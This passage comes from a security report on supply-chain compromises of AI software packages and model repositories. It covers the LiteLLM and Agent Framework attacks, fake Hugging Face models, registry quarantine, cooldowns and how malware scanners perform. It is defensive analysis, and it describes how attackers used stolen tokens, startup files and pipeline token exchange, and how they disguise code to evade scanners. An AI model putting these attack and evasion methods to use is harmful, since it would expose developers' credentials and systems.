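The March compromise probably did not lead directly to the October attack. The key that let the October attacker in became public on May 27, two months after the March compromise. In LiteLLM's account, every later step follows from that key, and none required a credential stolen in March. The same people could still have carried out both attacks, since the October attacker was unidentified when Martin wrote, but they would have needed a new way in.

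The pipeline that LiteLLM rebuilt after March gave some protection. The attacker failed to get the change to it approved in the normal way and had to use the owner's token. But Trusted Publishing and the signature did not help, because the release came from the approved pipeline.

LiteLLM's recovery was incomplete in a different way, because the company had cleaned up after one theft without making sure that the next leaked key would stop working. Trivy's maintainers and Ultralytics had also left old credentials working. A week before LiteLLM's October release, attackers broke into the hosting company Zeabur with administrator tokens that had no expiry date. According to *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026), the tokens dated from January 2024, and Zeabur had missed them when it replaced its credentials after a breach in August. The attackers read about 3.2 million customer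 settings of the kind that often hold passwords and keys, and Zeabur is closing down.

Each of these organisations knew it had a problem and began to fix it, but they seem not to have checked at the end whether the old keys still worked. Testing a key takes a few seconds, if somebody has a full list of them.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On October 23, Microsoft's security researchers published *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), a detailed analysis of the LiteLLM malware that covered its use of Python startup files. Twenty-five days later, someone used startup files to attack users of a Microsoft library.

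Agent Framework is Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, and developers download it about 41,000 times a week. On November 17, a malicious version, 1.26.1, appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC, and another, 1.26.2, followed 33 minutes later. Read (2026), in the Wiz analysis *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, found that both were gone by about 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives the time as roughly 21:20. The exposure window was therefore 45 to 55 minutes, the shortest of the cases here with good figures.

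How the attacker got in is still unclear. Read noticed that GitHub had no matching release and that the upload lacked the source archive that genuine versions normally include. This suggests that someone uploaded the files directly to PyPI, as in LiteLLM's March compromise. Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package, but Wiz has not linked the two incidents. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not explained the attack five days later.

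The malware mainly targeted Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. It read up to 60 files where developers keep credentials and searched the settings of other programs running on the same machine. On an Azure machine, it also requested access tokens for 12 cloud services. The second version renamed the startup files, so a search for the first version's files would miss it.

The second version could also get into Azure without finding a stored secret. GitHub's pipeline service can issue a short-lived token that Azure accepts in place of a password. Security teams recommend this arrangement because it leaves no permanent password to steal. The malware requested one of these tokens from inside the pipeline, and if the company's Azure account trusted that pipeline, the attacker could exchange the token for access. Short-lived tokens are still better than permanent ones, but they protect a pipeline much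 less once malicious code is running in it.

The damage was probably small because the attacker sent the stolen data to a free account on a public website for inspecting web traffic. Such an account stores at most 100 messages, and Wiz confirmed that this one captured no more than 50. A paid account or a private server could have collected far more. The affected organisations still had a serious problem, since each message could contain working credentials for a company's cloud. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that Microsoft had advised them to rebuild the affected systems and renew their credentials.

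### What the cases have in common

| Case | Way in | Exposure window | Who noticed | What the attackers took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Package with the same name on PyPI | Up to 5 days | Unclear | Login keys, personal files | PyTorch renamed the dependency |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Flaw in the build pipeline, then an old publishing token | About 12 hours for the first release | A user | Computing time | Four malicious releases before the attack stopped |
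| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing token | 2 hours 32 minutes | Users, after crashes | Credentials | New pipeline, clean release after 6 days |
| Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, May 2026 | Worm spreading across registries | — | Aikido | Credentials | Affected users had to replace all secrets |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked master key, then stolen GitHub tokens | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes for container images | Upwind researcher | Credentials, including AI providers' keys | All company tokens cancelled, new signing method |
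| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unconfirmed, probably a direct upload | 45–55 minutes | Unclear | Azure and pipeline credentials | Affected users had to rebuild and replace secrets |

Most of these attackers used valid credentials. Only the Ultralytics attacker got in through a software flaw, and even that attacker used a leftover token for the second round. Scanning LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities would have found nothing wrong before either attack, because the weakness was in how the company stored its keys.

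Attackers also use stolen credentials to reach more victims. The March attackers reached LiteLLM through a scanner, and the October attacker started with one GitHub token and ended up with three. AI providers' keys seem to have become targets in themselves. They can be sold or used to run models at somebody else's expense. Heaton counted six companies, including LiteLLM, that disclosed leaked secrets between October 14 and 21. Another of the six, the hosting company Railway, believes it was attacked as part of a series of attacks on platform companies, aimed at the AI keys that customers store with them.

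Outsiders raised the alarm in at least four of the six cases. Some were professional researchers who watch the registries, and others were users who noticed problems on their computers. The maintainers tended to find out late, sometimes because they were asleep. Anyone organising a response therefore has to be able to accept a warning from a stranger, at any hour, before the project has confirmed it.

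The exposure windows shortened from days in 2022 to under an hour in November 2026. This is encouraging, but six cases are too few to establish a trend, and security firms had good reason to watch these packages because they were popular.

### What case reports cannot show

The table includes only compromises that somebody discovered and disclosed, a limitation ReversingLabs also notes about its own list. The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. Ultralytics users received a program that consumed their computing power, and the March malware crashed laptops. A quieter attack on a less popular package, using fewer computing resources, would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

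In the October compromise, the attacker controlled LiteLLM's repositories for eleven days, and LiteLLM discovered this only after the malicious release came out. An attacker who wanted to read private code, or to slip a small change into a normal release, might have kept that access for months. All six cases involved software, so we can't tell from them how often attackers alter a model's weights. Such a change would not attract attention by stealing passwords or crashing laptops.

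Many of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell protection and so have a commercial interest in frequent and frightening incidents. Aikido's report on Agent Framework explains how its customers can detect the malware and invites everyone else to open an account, and Socket's website offers a sales line for people under attack. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, raised the same concern about the October analyses. The companies' descriptions of the malware are still fairly trustworthy, because several competitors usually examine the same files and would readily correct one another. Wiz also reported that the Agent Framework attacker had captured at most 50 messages, which makes the incident look less alarming.

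Wiz's figure of 49,000 downloads in October overstates the number of victims, because one company's pipelines can download a package hundreds of times, and some downloads come from researchers and automatic copying services. The number of affected organisations may not be known until much later, if ever. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that CloudSEK did not publish its figures on the March compromise until August, and that it pieced them together from stolen data the attackers had left in public.

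First accounts can also be wrong about what happened, even when the victim writes them honestly. LiteLLM initially thought that the October attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed server. It corrected this two days later and left the old text online with a warning. Other errors last longer, such as the mistaken exposure window of about forty minutes for the March attack, which Paddo's article still gave five months later.

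## How quickly harmful packages and models are found, and how far they spread

Six well-known attacks are a poor guide to how often harmful packages appear and how long they usually last. Security firms and researchers have tried to measure this across whole registries, but their totals differ widely. Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in the same year, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The two companies must be counting different things, so readers need to know what each one counts to interpret its total.

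The estimates for PyPI alone agree much more closely. ReversingLabs counted 891 malicious packages there in 2025, down from 1,575 the year before. *One Detector Fits All* scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day. *MalGuard* (2025) covered all 64,348 packages uploaded between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025, and its reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, or about three a day. Those rates would give roughly 900 to 1,100 packages a year. These are minimums because each team could confirm only what its own detector had flagged.

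Most malicious packages reach few people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI. Together they had 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 had three times that total in two and a half hours. Registry-wide averages therefore mostly describe obscure packages that attackers wrote from scratch, with only a few hijacked libraries among them.

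### How long harmful packages stay available

The exposure window is the time until somebody reports the package plus the time the registry then takes to block it. Most published statistics cover only one of the two.

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, about two-thirds of them within four hours, and the slowest took four days. These times exclude how long a package was available before anyone reported it. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, gives the example of num2words, a package that turns numbers into words. In July 2025, attackers tricked maintainers into logging in through a fake PyPI page and published two malicious releases, which stayed up for hours before anyone reported them. For LiteLLM in March, slightly more than half of the time the malicious code was available passed before the first report.

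Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work at registries, gives a much slower median of 39 hours for the more than 845,000 malicious packages that registries identified between 2019 and early 2025. *Open Source Package Ecosystem*, a web page of registry statistics, repeats the figure and adds that npm accounted for 98.5% of the malware. The median therefore reflects npm almost entirely, and it covers several years before PyPI built its current tools. It cannot be PyPI's median for handling reports in 2025, which was under four hours if PyPI handled two-thirds of them that fast. It could still be correct for npm, or for the whole time from upload to removal, but neither source explains what starting point it uses.

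The same problem affects comparisons over time. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before they were publicly reported. Comparing that average with PyPI's four hours does not show that the response has become a thousand times faster.

| Source | Sample | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Backstabber's Knife Collection* | Known malicious packages on several registries, to 2020 | Upload to public report | Mean 209 days, median 67 |
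| PyPI, 2023 | Email reports, March to August 2023 | Report to last reply | Most within about 8 hours |
| Alpha-Omega | 845,000 packages on several registries, 2019 to early 2025 | Removal, starting point not given | Median about 39 hours |
| PyPI, 2025 | More than 2,000 reports in 2025 | Report to completed handling | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 |

PyPI's two rows are the most comparable, and they suggest that PyPI already handled reports fairly quickly in 2023. The 2023 analysis left out seven replies that took more than 14 days, so slow cases were somewhat more common than it shows. PyPI also counts reports rather than packages, and several people may report the same package. It received 13 user reports about LiteLLM alone.

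### Who can trigger a quarantine

A quarantine on PyPI starts with a report. Anyone with a PyPI account can report a project using a button on its page. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced the button as a replacement for email. Approved security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also send reports through a separate interface. At first, only an administrator could impose a quarantine.

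In December 2024, PyPI proposed letting user reports trigger quarantine automatically. Under one version of the rule, reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user, would be enough. Further reports from ordinary users would not count, so a crowd of fake accounts could not take a genuine project offline. This precaution is sensible, given how many accounts the LiteLLM attackers used to flood GitHub. PyPI has since introduced an automatic system that gives extra weight to trusted reporters, but it had not published the details when it described the system in April 2026.

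Automatic quarantine is not always faster than quarantine by administrators. The system quarantined telnyx 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, while PyPI's administrators had taken 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM a few days earlier. The system probably had to wait for enough trusted people to report the package. Its main advantage is that it works while the administrators are asleep, and they can reverse a mistake in the morning. The one project that PyPI restored in 2024 had broken a rule against disguised code, and its owner fixed the problem.

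### Estimating how many copies went out

In the first hours of an attack, nobody has a reliable count of downloads. A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

E = D × t × f

E is the number of malicious downloads, D is the package's normal downloads per hour, t is the number of hours the release was available, and f is the share of installations that take the newest version.

Suppose an agency learns of the March 2026 LiteLLM attack while it is still going on. The agency assumes that the library gets 3.6 million downloads a day, or 150,000 an hour, and that the malicious release will be available for three hours. If every installation takes the newest version, the release will be downloaded 450,000 times, which is the upper limit. If the agency guesses that only one installation in ten takes the newest version, the estimate falls to 45,000.

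PyPI later counted more than 119,000. It put normal traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute and the window at 2 hours and 32 minutes.

| | D (per hour) | t (hours) | f | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 150,000 | 3 | 1 | 450,000 |
| Early guess | 150,000 | 3 | 0.1 | 45,000 |
| PyPI's figures | 102,000 | 2.53 | 0.46 | 119,000 |

The early guess is too low by a factor of about 2.6. The guess for f was too low by even more, but the agency also set D and t too high, which offset part of the error. The last row gives a realistic value of f for the next attack on a popular AI library. It does not confirm the formula, because PyPI calculated its 40–50% range for f from the same download count.

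That value can change. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads over 104 minutes in LiteLLM's October compromise, which would imply an f of about 0.28 if normal traffic was the same as in March. More users may have pinned their versions by then, but a loss of users after the first attack would also have lowered the count.

Download rates also vary within a day. FutureSearch counted 46,996 malicious downloads in the first 46 minutes of the March attack, or about 1,000 a minute. If its count is comparable with PyPI's, the rate then fell to about 680 a minute. An estimate based on a weekly average could easily be wrong by half for any one hour, so an early warning should give a range.

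### Why downloads are not victims

A download is only a request for a file, and many requests come from build pipelines, researchers and automatic copying services. Some downloaded files also do no harm. In the first 46 minutes of the March attack, 14,532 of the downloads were of version 1.82.7, which harmed only users of LiteLLM's proxy.

FutureSearch also counted 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by pip, Python's standard installer, and treated each as a separate environment where the malware had run. Even if that is right, many of those environments were probably pipeline machines that existed for a few minutes, and many probably belonged to the same companies. The number of infected machines doesn't measure the damage either, because one machine with the right credentials can expose a whole company.

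Download counts can also be too low. Many companies keep an internal copy of the packages they use, so PyPI may record one download when a thousand machines install the file. LiteLLM warned anyone who had built a container image during the attack, because the image might contain the malicious version. Every machine that later starts from an infected image gets the malware without contacting PyPI.

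Quarantine does not reach these copies. Installers also cache downloaded packages on each computer, and FutureSearch told users to search their caches for the malicious startup file. Public mirrors copy a registry so that users elsewhere can download from a nearby server. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) explains that mirrors do not stay synchronised with the main registry, so packages remain on them after the registry removes them. The researchers used this delay to collect malware that the registries had already deleted. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages, in 7,200 versions, on the major mirrors of PyPI.

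An organisation checking whether an attack reached it therefore needs to search beyond the end of the exposure window on PyPI. It also needs to check its own caches, images and mirrors, and remove the release from them before rebuilding anything.

### The fake OpenAI model

Download counts on model repositories are even less reliable, because attackers can inflate them to attract victims. On May 7, 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word, mainly adding an instruction to run a script.

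HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message. The attacker could change the command without editing the repository, so a scan of the repository would not have found the downloaded malware.

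The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Some people may have trusted the repository because it seemed popular. It is unknown how many people ran the script, but the number was surely far below 244,000, since a download alone did nothing.

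This was an impersonation, because nobody altered OpenAI's own model, but the effect on victims and the remedy were much the same as for a malicious release. HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The repository had reached the top of the trending list but lasted less than a day. HiddenLayer also found six less popular repositories under another account with an almost identical script, including some that imitated popular Chinese models. The attacker had uploaded all six on April 24, nearly two weeks earlier, and they had apparently attracted no attention.

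### How risky models spread

Wider surveys of model files mostly measure risk, because many files can run code without doing anything harmful. The security company Protect AI scans Hugging Face and publishes a list of the models it considers unsafe. By April 2025 it had scanned 1.4 million repositories, and by January 2026 the list had 16,977 models, or roughly 1%. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced where these models spread.

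The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each flagged model and found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in the code of 5,040 projects. Some of those projects also produce packages, 185 in total, mostly container images. On Hugging Face, the flagged models appeared in 1,239 hosted applications and were the basis for 419 other models.

The database covers hidden malicious code, altered model structures and operations that are merely unsafe. The flagged model with the most references in code is a tiny test model that belongs to Hugging Face. The database also includes YOLO11, an image recognition model published by Ultralytics, with 100 derived models. The 5,040 projects cannot all be counted as victims, because a flag is only a reason to examine a model, and a model's name in a program's code does not prove that anybody ran the program.

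The study is more useful for showing where a harmful model would spread. One flagged text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, appears in 449 GitHub projects and 82 hosted applications, and other developers have made 24 new models from it. Only four of those 24 had moved to the safer Safetensors format. The others kept the older, riskier format, and most had never been scanned.

Removing the original model would not fix the models derived from it. A software project that depends on a bad package will normally get the corrected version the next time it installs, but a derived model is a separate file that already contains the original's weights, with some changes. Someone would have to find each derived model, and its owner would then have to remake it from a clean one. Nguyen and colleagues counted only derived models whose uploaders had labeled them with the model they started from,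 so the true total is probably well above 419.

Developers also do little to protect themselves. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in how 817 projects used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its file was safe. Often the code passed the model's name to a loading function, sometimes with a setting that allows scripts from the model's repository to run.

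Neither HiddenLayer nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how long harmful models usually stay available. PyPI's times can't be used as an estimate, because scanners on Hugging Face often only attach a warning to a model, which remains available for download. Thousands of projects have evidently used flagged models despite these warnings.

### What a waiting period prevents

Users can reduce their own exposure by setting the waiting period, or cooldown, that PyPI recommends before installing new releases. William Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, argued for cooldowns in November 2025 after examining ten prominent attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the window of attack was shorter than a week in eight of them. Woodruff concluded that waiting a week would cut exposure by 80–90% at no cost.

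That is probably too optimistic for attacks in general, since the ten prominent cases include only attacks that somebody discovered. But it fits the AI cases well. A three-day wait would have blocked both LiteLLM compromises, the telnyx attack and the attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework, if it had applied everywhere users obtained the software, including container images.

Datadog points out that waiting does nothing about accidental flaws. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that vulnerabilities in npm packages existed for a median of about 71 months before anyone publicly disclosed them, so waiting an extra week makes no difference to a typical flaw.

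Waiting a week to install a security fix can be very risky, because attackers can read the published fix to learn what the flaw was. Some update tools exempt security fixes from the wait, but this works only if somebody has published a warning about the flaw. If maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, users who wait remain unprotected.

The exception for urgent fixes could also help attackers. One reader commenting on Brockmeier's (2026) *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* argued that if maintainers can make users update at once, an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can too. Another replied that few attackers would want to attach a public security notice to their malware, since it would draw experts' attention. That answer is reasonable for now, but whoever issues the notices has to check them before they override anybody's waiting period.

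Few projects so far wait before updating. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates. Only 135 of them adopted a waiting period, usually of seven days, between July 2025, when GitHub introduced the setting, and April 2026. Others may have used a different tool, since npm and several other installers now have similar settings. Brockmeier notes that these settings go by at least ten different names. Mistakes are easy to make. One project in the study misspelled the setting, and Dependabot treated its waiting period as zero.

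Of the 75 projects that adopted the setting purely for security, 43 did so after an automatic checker warned them that it was missing. Warnings and good defaults may therefore increase adoption more than general advice does.

### If everyone waited

One objection to waiting is that somebody has to install a release before anyone can discover the malware in it. Cal Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait are relying on others to be hacked first. Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. Woodruff also thinks some people will always want the newest version.

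The record partly supports each of them. In March, the malware in LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed users' computers. If everyone had been waiting, those crashes would not have happened, and someone would have had to find the malware by inspecting the files. In October, a researcher at a security firm reported the malicious release within 27 minutes. The academic scans of PyPI also found malware by examining files, without waiting for victims. But users had been downloading the 219 packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* for up to three months before that team reported them, so the existing scanners had missed them.

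Harmful releases of popular AI libraries would probably still be found within a few days, because several companies examine each new version. Malware in obscure packages might go undetected for longer than it does now. Attackers would also have a reason to write code that looks harmless or stays inactive until the waiting period ends.

Paterson would prefer the registry to hold each new release for a few days, during which scanners and volunteers could examine it, and to notify all the project's maintainers that a release was coming. A stolen publishing token would then be much less useful to an attacker. In October, LiteLLM's staff were asleep when the malicious version came out, and even a one-day delay would have given them time to see the notice and stop the release. A delay at the registry would also protect users who have never heard of waiting periods.

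Woodruff agreed that such a queue would be better but doubted that registries could take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. A maintainer with several packages that depend on one another might have to wait for each in turn. Urgent fixes would need a way around the queue, which raises the same question of who decides what is urgent. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April 2026. According to Hopper, its developers have discussed letting maintainers upload and test a draft release before publishing it. A queue could build on that. For now, each organisation has to set its own waiting period and exceptions.

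## How well tools detect malicious packages and model files

A waiting period protects users only if somebody finds the malware before the period ends. Experts can't read every new release, so registries and security firms use automatic tools to pick out the suspicious ones. A tool can scan a file, run it and record what it does, or restrict what it can do.

### Reading, running and restricting

Most scanners read a file without running it, looking for suspicious content such as code that collects passwords and sends them over the network. This is fast. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed GuardDog, a free scanner from Datadog, at 2.55 seconds per package. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) measured median times between 0.06 and 2.5 seconds for scanners of model files. But genuine software also downloads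 files and starts other programs, so a scanner has to infer the purpose from the code. Scanners also miss attacks in file formats they can't read and attacks that use functions not on their lists of dangerous ones.

Other tools run the package or load the model in isolation and record what it does. Ali and Case's ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Because these tools observe only what happens during the test, they may miss malware that needs software the test machine lacks or that waits for a certain time or input.

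A restricted loader lets a model use only an approved list of functions while it loads, and stops the model if it calls any other. *PickleBall* describes a loader that derives this list from the source code of the library that made the model. Deriving the list takes about 14 seconds per library, and loading then takes a median of 1.75% longer. The loader sometimes blocks genuine models because they need a function that isn't on the list. It also doesn't protect against attacks that start after loading.

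Even the slower tools take little time compared with how long an attack lasts. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed malicious package releases and found that they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Accuracy is a harder problem than speed. None of these methods can find a backdoor in a model's weights, because altered weights don't run any code of their own.

### Tests on model files

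PickleBall's developers collected 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models, and other researchers have since tested their own tools on the same collection. The table combines results from *PickleBall* and from Ali and Case.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
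| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Restricts loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 84 | 51 |

ModelShield appears to miss almost half of the attacks, but most of these misses are less serious than they look. The tool runs each model on made-up input and records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting an address. It then compares these requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It raises an alarm if a model reads a login key and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the key.

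Ali and Case examined all 37 files that ModelShield missed. One contained no attack, four failed before doing anything, and 23 ran without causing harm; most of these only printed a message. Of the other nine, five needed software that the test machine lacked and four targeted Windows. ModelShield therefore caught 47 of 56 working attacks, or 84%. It caught five more after Ali and Case installed the missing software.

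*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, RE-MOAT, which flags any behaviour outside a list of what ordinary models do, instead of looking for known attacks. The researchers made the list by observing about 1,600 models while they were being loaded and while they produced answers. In one test, RE-MOAT caught all 31 exploits, although the researchers had written no rules for any of them. They estimate that an experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add support for another machine-learning framework.

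On a slightly corrected version of the PickleBall collection, RE-MOAT raised no false alarms. It detected 59 of 80 malicious models, and the 21 it missed only print a message or fail to run. Counting those 21 as harmless is fair if the goal is to protect a computer. The operators of a model repository would probably still want to know about a file that prints a message on loading, since its author may be rehearsing an attack.

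Results also depend on how researchers set up a tool. Fickling, another pickle scanner, missed 82 of the 84 malicious models in Ali and Case's test because it could not read many of the files. In the RE-MOAT comparison, which used Fickling's protection during loading, Fickling missed none.

The restricted loaders stopped every attack, but they also blocked many genuine models. PickleBall loaded all 76 models made with one popular text library but only 15 of 51 made with Ultralytics' YOLOv11. PyTorch's own restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, could load none of those 51. It would also have refused at least one model in each of 219 of the 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. Some developers turn the protection off in response. The text-processing library flair does this automatically because its models would not load otherwise.

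### Labels that promise too much

Digregorio and colleagues also tested the scanners on Hugging Face in their 2025 study of loading tools. Hugging Face runs several scanners on each file and shows users the most serious result. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded working exploits for the flaws they had found, several weeks after those flaws became public.

Hugging Face labeled two of the exploits "Safe" although none of its scanners could examine the files. Both exploits used Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a secure way to share models. One scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the website displayed these results as "Safe". The scanners also marked harmless Keras models as "Unsafe" because the models contained a type of component that can carry code.

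Such labels affect what people are willing to load. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and showed them two versions of a short program that loads a Keras model. Respondents rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 with the "safe_mode" setting off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The survey was small and the respondents were not a random sample, but the effect was large. But Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider the setting reliable enough to be a security barrier. A label such as "not scanned" would at least have been accurate for Skops files.

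### Language models as reviewers

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular, harmless ones. GuardDog, which relies on fixed rules, caught 90% of the malicious packages. A cruder tool caught 98.7% but also flagged 86% of the harmless packages.

Two of the tools used GPT-4.1 mini to review the code. IntelGuard caught 94% of the malicious packages, while a reconstruction of a published method called SocketAI caught 44%. The SocketAI reconstruction had the model judge the code without outside examples and then challenge its own conclusions, which often led it to abandon a correct answer. It took 146 seconds per package. IntelGuard first looked up similar code in a collection built from more than 8,000 reports on earlier attacks and gave the model these examples for comparison. It wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages, or 1.5%.

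IntelGuard's score may be somewhat inflated, since its collection could include reports on some of the attacks in the test. Still, the information given to the language model mattered at least as much in this comparison as the model itself, so a registry can't judge such a tool by its model alone.

More recent models have trouble with very large files. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 512 large files from npm packages. Existing review systems analysed only 69.1–85.7% of the files, often skipping those larger than a model can take in at once. This is a practical danger. When attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, in June 2026, the malicious code was in a 4.5-megabyte file.

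Researchers at the security firm Socket wrote a program that simplifies each file before passing it to the language model. The share of files analysed rose to at least 98.8%, and the share of malicious files missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. The extra step took a median of 30 seconds. A registry could easily spend that long on the largest files.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose developers publish 100,000 releases in a day and 20 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

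| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 20 | 99,980 |
| Flagged | 19 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 98,980 |

The scanner raises about 1,019 alarms, and 19 of them are real:

19 ÷ (19 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%

More than 98% of the scanner's alarms are false, even though it seems accurate, because harmless releases are far more common than malicious ones. Detecting every malicious release would add only one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 harmless releases.

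If the registry blocked every flagged release automatically, it would take about 1,000 genuine releases offline each day, including some urgent security fixes. Checking those releases by hand would take about 17 hours a day at the one minute per alarm that *One Detector Fits All* assumes. PyPI's maintainers had about 20 minutes a week for this work, according to interviews cited in the same paper. PyPI started a trial of automatic scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because of false alarms.

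A registry could act only when two scanners agree, but this helps less when the scanners make some of the same mistakes. In the test by Guo and colleagues, GuardDog flagged about 179 harmless packages and IntelGuard 108. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have flagged only about three of the same harmless packages. The published results imply that both flagged about 29, presumably because the same unusual packages trigger both tools. On the imaginary day, this pair would catch about 17 of the 20 malicious releases and still raise about 400 false alarms. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since the test used popular packages, which cause more of them than most.

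A scanner's alarm therefore justifies having a person review a release, but usually doesn't justify blocking it. PyPI's automatic quarantine avoids much of this problem because it relies on reports from trusted researchers, who have normally examined the package first. Reviewers with limited time should start with flagged releases of widely used packages, where a missed attack would do the most damage.

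Most scanner alerts were also false alarms in a test on models from a real registry. Ali and Case ran four file-reading scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield detected five of those eight.

Malicious releases are more common on PyPI than in the example. In the 37-day scan by *One Detector Fits All*, 216 releases were malicious, or about one in 425. The researchers could limit how many false alarms their scanner raised.

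| Harmless releases flagged | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |

At the 0.1% setting, the scanner would have given PyPI's staff about two false alarms a day, a manageable number, but it would have missed more than half of the malicious releases.

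Companies can use a stricter scanner because they have fewer packages to check. When the same team monitored the 584 packages that a large software company used, the 10% setting produced only 46 false alarms in 37 days. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which another company scanned 2,672 packages over two months. The tool flagged 9.24% of them, or about four a day, and experts found every flagged package harmless. The trials show that the workload is bearable, but neither seems to have included a real attack, so they don't show whether the scanners would catch one.

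### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Scanners do much worse when attackers disguise their code. The best standard detector in *One Detector Fits All* caught 95% of malicious packages in a laboratory test but only 24% after the researchers disguised them. Training the detector on disguised examples raised the 24% to 87%, though only against the same kinds of disguise.

Scanners for model files have similar weaknesses. Ali and Case tested scanners on 25 published ways of hiding an attack in pickle-based models. ModelScan caught 9, and ModelAudit, the best of the four scanners that read the file, caught 19. ModelShield caught all 25, and also caught four attacks on another format that the other scanners could not tell apart from harmless models. The test favoured ModelShield because it runs the model, and these techniques hide harmful code from someone reading the file without changing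 what the code does when it runs. An attacker who knew about the tool could try to keep the code inactive during that run. RE-MOAT's developers acknowledge that their tool has no defence against this, but say they know of no malicious model that does it.

Guo and colleagues found no attempt to evade detection in 80.3% of the malicious npm packages they studied, probably because npm does not scan packages before publishing them. If registries started blocking releases that scanners flagged, more attackers would presumably try to evade detection, and detection rates would fall below those measured today.

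### From the laboratory to live registries

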